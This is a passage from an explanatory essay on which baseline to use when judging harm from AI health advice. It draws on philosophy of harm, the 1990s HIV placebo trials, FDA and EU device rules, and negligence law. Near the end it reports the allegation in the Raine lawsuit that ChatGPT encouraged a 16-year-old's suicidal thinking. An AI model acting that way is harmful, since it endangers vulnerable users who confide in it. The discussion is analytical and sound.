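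Comparing average utilities always avoids the circle, but the order of the treatments depends on how good we think each outcome is. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, strong antibiotics come first with an average of 6, ahead of weak antibiotics (5) and no treatment (4.2). If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses, with no treatment at 6.7, weak antibiotics at 5.8 and strong antibiotics at 5. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order, and differ mainly in how bad drug-resistant disease is compared with latent infection.

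The same thing could happen with AI advice. In this invented example, three groups of 100 people are ill for the following number of days.

| Group | AI advice | Web search | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an infection that needs treatment | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Have a rare problem that one good website explains | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Would recover quickly if left alone | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 5 |

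AI advice is better than a web search for 200 of the 300 people, and a web search is better than no advice for 200. But no advice is better than AI advice for 200. The headline "Most people do better without AI" would be true, even though AI advice reduces the average length of illness from five days to two.

Even if most people do better with AI than with a search, and most do better with a search than with no advice, researchers can't conclude that AI advice is better than no advice. They can combine average differences, because the difference between AI and search plus the difference between search and no advice equals the difference between AI and no advice. The two studies being combined must still measure the same outcome in similar people.

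A circle can't arise when each person's outcome is either good or bad and every person counts equally. The number of people saved minus the number harmed is then the difference in risk, as in the net-effect formula. But many effects of health advice, such as pain, anxiety and delay, vary in degree.

### How defenders of the counterfactual definition reply

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) argue in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that the circle comes from splitting one choice among three options into three separate choices between two. They would instead give each option a single score based on what would happen to each person under all three. Scores are numbers, so ranking options by them can't produce a circle. For example, we could give an option one point each time it does better for a person than one of the other options. In the example of AI, search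 and no advice, each option gets 300 points, so they tie.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the ranking of two options can now depend on what else is on the list. Koch and colleagues give an example in which two options swap places when the third is replaced with a different one. Whether a chatbot ranked above a web search could therefore depend on whether the list also included a nurse line. The tie also shows that a single score is only as sensible as the rule that produces it, since this rule still ignores the 12 days of illness.

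Koch and colleagues also defend giving extra weight to harm that a decision causes. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had objected to this using the example of Russian roulette. A player can choose a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of death. If a life saved counts half as much as a death caused, the scoring can favour the one-in-six chance, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail. If the outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail would prevent the rearrest of about 14% of defendants but cause the rearrest of about another 12%. A judge could reasonably decide that this small net gain doesn't justify the harm the court would cause.

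Someone with a sudden headache is more like the roulette player, because they want the lowest chance of a bad outcome and have little reason to care what causes that outcome. A company or health service that provides the advice is closer to the judge, because it is responsible for the injuries its advice causes but may not be responsible for those it fails to prevent.

But a provider that wants to give extra weight to the harm it causes still has to estimate that harm. According to Koch and colleagues, the counterfactual scores that researchers can calculate exactly from an ordinary trial are those that add up a separate value for the outcome under each option, ignoring how the outcomes combine in one person. With only two options, such a score always ranks them the same way as some ordinary score based only on the chosen option and its actual outcome. In a choice between AI advice and a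 web search, the provider can therefore use a rule based on averages, plan for the worst case within Kallus's limits, or assume something about individual users that no trial can test.

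## Which baseline fits which decision?

No single baseline fits every decision about AI health advice, because different decisions involve different alternatives. The woman with a severe headache at eleven at night must decide where to turn. The company behind the chatbot must decide whether to let it answer questions like hers, and a regulator must decide whether the company may offer it. If she follows the chatbot's advice to wait and dies, a court may have to decide whether the advice caused her death.

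Most of the baselines in the earlier examples were descriptive, or estimates of what would have happened to the person without AI advice. A baseline can also be normative, or what the person had a right to, even if they would never have got it. In many arguments about AI health advice, one side is using a descriptive baseline and the other a normative one.

### What would have happened and what someone had a right to

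The main descriptive view in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Hanna (2015) formulates it in *Harm*, an event harms a person overall if the person would be better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the world most like ours apart from that event. The account is intuitive and has had many defenders. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) addresses five objections to it.

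The counterfactual baseline has trouble with omissions. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them for himself. Robin is worse off than if he had received the clubs, yet hardly anyone would say Batman harmed him. If Robin had already paid for the clubs and a shop assistant refused to hand them over, most people would say the assistant harmed him. Robin lacks the clubs in both cases, but he had a right to them only in the second. Likewise, when a chatbot leaves out a warning sign, whether the company harmed the user or just failed to help may depend on what the company owed the user.

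The counterfactual account also faces the pre-emption problem, which arises when a second cause would have done the same damage if the first had not. Suppose the woman would otherwise have asked a rival company's chatbot, which would also have told her to wait until morning. On this account, the first chatbot didn't harm her, because she would have been just as badly off without it. By the same reasoning, ten companies with equally bad chatbots could each truthfully claim that withdrawing their own would make no difference, even if withdrawing all ten would have led her to call a nurse.

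In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman notes that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the counterfactual account, or even the concept of harm. Immerman instead defends a revised version of the account. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a rival view, that an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. With this historical baseline, we don't have to imagine what a rival chatbot would have told the woman. But people who ask about symptoms are often getting worse already, so comparing before and after can't by itself show what the advice did.

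Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that the counterfactual account has problems because it judges every act by the same criterion. Thieme holds that a situation raises questions about what is good for a person, and only some alternatives are relevant to those questions. This view fits AI health advice well. A nurse line is a relevant alternative when the woman is deciding whom to ask, but the answer the company should have given her matters more when a court is deciding whether the company should pay for her death.

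A normative baseline defines harm as giving people less than we owe them. This makes it circular to say, as we often do, that a company owes its users careful advice because careless advice harms them. We need some independent reason for the duty, such as a promise, a law or a professional standard. Descriptive baselines avoid this circularity, but they can make a bad situation look acceptable just because it is normal.

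### The HIV trials of the 1990s

Medical researchers had a very similar argument about trials of HIV drugs. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that zidovudine (AZT) reduced the rate of mother-to-child HIV transmission from 25.5% to 8.3%. Mothers took it during pregnancy and labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The drug cost about $800 for each mother and baby, far more than most of the worst-affected countries could afford. Researchers in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean therefore began testing shorter, cheaper treatments, mostly against a placebo.

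In 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the US consumer group Public Citizen called the placebo trials unethical. They argued that researchers should compare the cheaper treatments with the full course, which doctors already knew to work. In their view, women in poor countries got no treatment because of drug prices and government budgets, so "no treatment" was not a medical standard of care.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defended the trials. They said health ministries needed to know whether an affordable treatment was better than what their patients were getting. A trial showing that a short course was worse than the full course would be little help to a country that couldn't pay for the full one.

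Two trials in Thailand show how much the comparison mattered. In one, a short course of AZT roughly halved transmission, from 18.9% with a placebo to 9.4%. The other trial had no placebo group and compared courses of different lengths. Its shortest course was similar, though not identical, to the one in the first trial. Researchers stopped giving it after an early analysis found transmission of 10.5%, more than double the 4.1% with the longest course, which was the best treatment available.

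The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, now takes a position between the two sides. The World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* lists a meeting in São Paulo on the ethics of placebos among the eight regional and topical meetings held for the 2024 revision. Under paragraph 33 of the current text, the benefits, risks, burdens and effectiveness of a new intervention "must be tested against those of the best proven intervention(s)", with two exceptions:

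- Researchers may use a placebo or no intervention if no proven intervention exists.
- They may use a placebo, no intervention or something other than the best proven intervention if there are "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons". Participants must then face no "additional risks of serious or irreversible harm" from missing the best proven intervention.

The paragraph ends with a warning to take extreme care to avoid abuse of the second exception.

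By this standard, researchers could give some people with colds a chatbot and others no advice, but they could not forbid half of a group with sudden severe headaches to seek help. Researchers therefore can't directly set up the comparison that matters most to supporters of AI advice, which is with people who would do nothing about a serious illness.

The HIV trials are an imperfect precedent for AI health advice. The researchers decided what their control group received and could have bought AZT for a few hundred women. A company that releases a chatbot isn't keeping anyone from a doctor, and it can't supply doctors to everyone who lacks one. But it can decide which of its models people get. If it gave paying customers a safer model than everyone else, it could defend the worse model as better than nothing, and Lurie and Wolfe's objection would largely apply.

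### Choosing where to turn tonight

The woman with the headache should compare the chatbot with the best source of help she can reach in the next few minutes, not with what she would probably have done otherwise. If she was about to go to sleep but could call a nurse line, the chatbot may be the wrong choice even if it is better than sleep. She also shouldn't compare it with care that the health system owes her but that she can't get tonight, such as a visit to a family doctor if the surgery is closed at eleven at night.

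She can also use more than one source. Asking a chatbot before calling the nurse line takes a few minutes and does little harm unless she decides not to call because of its answer. Asking only the chatbot is risky when someone who could do more for her is available.

This baseline is hard to use because the best source depends on how ill she is, which is what she is trying to find out. A chatbot may be as good as a nurse for a cold, and much quicker, but if she has bleeding around the brain, even a good nurse can only send her to hospital. She can't tell from average error rates which case is hers. She can partly get around this by acting on signs that need no medical training to notice, such as a headache that reached full strength within seconds. If she has such a sign, she should go straight to emergency care, however the chatbot and the nurse line compare on average.

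### Releasing or restricting a feature

A developer can have a chatbot give health advice, withhold it, ask questions first, restrict some topics or direct certain users elsewhere. The right baseline is therefore the best version the developer could feasibly release, with each version judged by what would happen to its likely users.

Comparing a feature only with having no feature is too lenient a test. In the invented area with few doctors, the chatbot prevented 1.7 bad outcomes per 1,000 users, or 2.9 if it successfully urged people who could see a doctor to go. A developer that released the weaker version could say it was saving lives, even though 1.2 more people per 1,000 would have a bad outcome than with the better one. Such improvements can be as simple as the short instruction to ask questions first that Hua and colleagues tested.

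The main objection is that the developer would be setting its own test. It has the conversations but knows little about what users would otherwise have done, and it has a financial reason to assume they would have done nothing. It could partly answer the objection by publishing its assumptions before release and letting outside researchers check them against surveys and medical records.

### Marginal risk

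AI safety researchers have a similar concept called marginal risk, the risk that a new system adds beyond that of existing tools. It comes up most often in debates about misuse. If a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, its marginal risk depends on how much its explanation adds to what people can find in textbooks or through a search engine. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that research on openly released models had not done enough to make this comparison. For AI health advice, marginal risk is r(AI) − r(k), where k is the set of tools already available.

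Critics object that standards can slip because each new tool becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose a company's rule is that a new model may lead to at most one more bad outcome per 1,000 users than the last one. If the first model leads to 10, the tenth model after it could lead to 20, even though every release met the rule.

Competition can have the same effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe risks such as biological weapons, not everyday health advice. In the April 2025 version, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But this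 is the pre-emption problem again, because if every company reasons this way, the marginal risk of each product can be close to zero while the products together do a lot of harm.

One solution is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every new chatbot with the sources people used before chatbots existed. But a fixed baseline goes out of date: even if most chatbots became very safe, a company could still release a much worse one because it was better than a 2020 web search. Requiring new models to match both the fixed baseline and the best current tool would prevent this, but it might block a cheaper model for people who can't get the best one.

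### What regulators compare with

A regulator makes one decision for millions of people, so its starting baseline should be the mix of things those people would do if it banned the product, which could include using a different chatbot. Existing rules mostly use simpler baselines.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices by comparing them with older ones. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, a company using this route must show that its device is "as safe and effective" as a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. An FDA page archived in 2008 says the predicate is usually a recently cleared device. Each cleared device can therefore become the baseline for the next, which raises the same worry as marginal risk.

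A health chatbot may have no obvious predicate, meaning an already marketed device to compare it with. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In August, the FDA (2026) had asked for public comments on how to evaluate such devices, and its discussion paper suggests testing them somewhat as medical boards test doctors. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two comparators from the paper, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". If the median clinician missed 8% of emergencies, a chatbot that missed 5% would pass by that standard but might fail against the panel.

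Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also unsure whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists. For tools that clinicians use, the FDA might test the clinician and the device as a team. None of these comparisons uses a web search or no advice as the baseline, though that is what many people would otherwise have.

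Under the evidence standards of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, makers of higher-risk digital health tools should compare them with the care patients currently get. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits, taking into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art", and the maker must also consider the alternative treatments currently available. NICE's baseline is mainly a description of existing care, while the EU's state of the art can be a higher standard than the care patients actually receive.

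The next table applies some of these comparators to the chatbot from the last section's first invented example, which led to 12 bad outcomes per 1,000 users. The figure for the older device is also invented.

| Comparator | Bad outcomes per 1,000 | Result for the chatbot (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Older device on the market | 15 | Better |
| Clinician | 6 | Worse |
| What users would have done, few doctors | 13.7 | Better |
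| What users would have done, plenty of doctors | 9.5 | Worse |

A regulator that insisted on the clinician standard would ban the chatbot everywhere, including where it prevents harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access to beneficial tools. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, which have money at stake, but the table shows that the concern can be valid.

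A more serious objection to using people's actual alternatives is that a regulator would accept worse advice for people who already have worse care. This might also keep their care bad, if governments then saw less need to train doctors. A reasonable compromise is to use the actual alternatives to decide whether to permit a product, but add a minimum standard that applies everywhere, such as recognising textbook emergencies and always giving crisis information to someone who describes suicidal thoughts. Developers should be able to meet this standard, because one they couldn't meet would amount to a ban.

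The FDA is far from settling these questions. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises the paper for not explaining how developers should decide on the criteria a device has to meet, a question that arguably comes before how to test it. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), expects that formal policy could take months or years.

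It is also unclear which chatbots count as medical devices. Under the FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. But the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of this software, including programs that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. A chatbot can do much the same in conversation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January revision still focused on tools for professionals and left questions about consumer tools and AI unanswered.

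### Selling a chatbot as a health adviser

A company's claims about its product can determine which rules apply. Under *General Wellness* (2026), FDA doesn't intend to check whether low-risk products for purposes such as fitness, sleep or stress management meet its device requirements. A product falls outside this policy if its labelling, advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases, recommend specific clinical action or claim clinical accuracy. Software for a healthy lifestyle that has no connection to disease isn't legally a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

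This gives companies an incentive to make warnings vaguer and less useful. A good answer to the woman with the headache would mention possible bleeding around the brain and tell her to go to hospital at once, but naming a disease or urging specific action takes a product outside the wellness policy. The policy lets some wellness products suggest that seeing a professional could help, as long as they don't name a disease.

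Marketing also changes the descriptive baseline, because it changes who uses the product. Suppose the chatbot has 1,000 users in the area with few doctors and prevents 1.7 bad outcomes among them. The company then advertises it as a health adviser and attracts 500 more people, who would all otherwise have seen a clinician. At the earlier rates, the new users have three more bad outcomes than they would have had, so the chatbot now does net harm even though its answers are no worse than before.

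Taking on the job of helping someone can also raise the normative standard. English and American law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts to help may have to do it with reasonable care, especially if the other person relies on them. Publishers have usually had more protection. In 1991, a US appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and ruled against two readers who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants.

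A chatbot that answers a question about one person's symptoms is more like an adviser than an encyclopedia, especially if its developer presents it as an adviser. OpenAI has called AI a "healthcare ally" and published the story of a woman whose mother went to hospital after ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke. A company that uses such stories to attract users can't fairly ask us to judge its product as only a search engine, and a disclaimer in small print shouldn't change that. Regulators and courts should also look at how people use the product, because if only marketing counted, companies could avoid the higher standard for advisers by advertising more vaguely.

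### Deciding whether the advice caused a death

In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the damage. The court's baseline is what would have happened if the defendant had acted with reasonable care. This baseline is partly normative, because it depends on what the defendant should have done, and partly descriptive, because the court must then determine what would have followed.

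An English case from the 1960s shows why both parts matter. A night watchman went to hospital vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The doctor on duty didn't examine him and sent word that he should go home to bed. He died a few hours later. The judge found the hospital negligent but rejected his widow's claim, because treatment would probably have come too late to save him.

The opposite happened in a case closer to AI health advice. In 2010, Michael Darnley went to a London emergency department with a head injury. The receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, but a nurse would have assessed him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage from bleeding inside his skull. The UK Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2018. The trial judge had found that he would have stayed if he had known the true waiting time, and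 that prompt treatment would have led to a nearly full recovery.

The court compared the receptionist's answer with an accurate one, not with having no receptionist. If courts treat chatbots the same way, a company couldn't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same bad advice. That would deal with the pre-emption problem in the two-chatbot example. But a judge would still have to decide what a reasonably careful chatbot would have told the woman, without a settled standard for doing so. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them.

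Proving causation can be even harder. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 40 of every 100 people with a brain haemorrhage die if they wait until morning, and 30 die if they go to hospital at once. Assume that going at once never kills anyone who would have survived the wait. The delay then causes 10 of the 40 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 25%. Courts usually require more than 50%, so without further evidence all 40 families would lose, including the 10 whose relatives the delay killed. But if a scan showed that the woman bled again at four in the morning, when she could already have been in surgery, the chance in her case might be much higher.

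Some courts compensate patients for losing a chance of survival. In 1983, the Supreme Court of Washington State allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. In 2005, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a similar claim by a man whose chance of surviving ten years had fallen from 42% to 25%.

The strongest argument against leaving the matter to courts is that they hear only from people the advice failed, or their families, because nobody it saved has a reason to sue. If the company had to pay damages for every death that better advice could have prevented, it might withdraw a chatbot that was saving lives. But protecting it from all such claims would remove a strong reason to fix faults it knows about. A court can reduce this problem by asking whether the company could have prevented the bad answer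 at reasonable cost, which is close to the baseline that fits the developer's decision.

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death involves both kinds of baseline. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that the company had released it without adequate safeguards. In its response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His history bears on what might have happened without the chatbot, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI owed a 16-year-old who was telling ChatGPT he wanted to die, or whether he would have lived if it had responded as it should.
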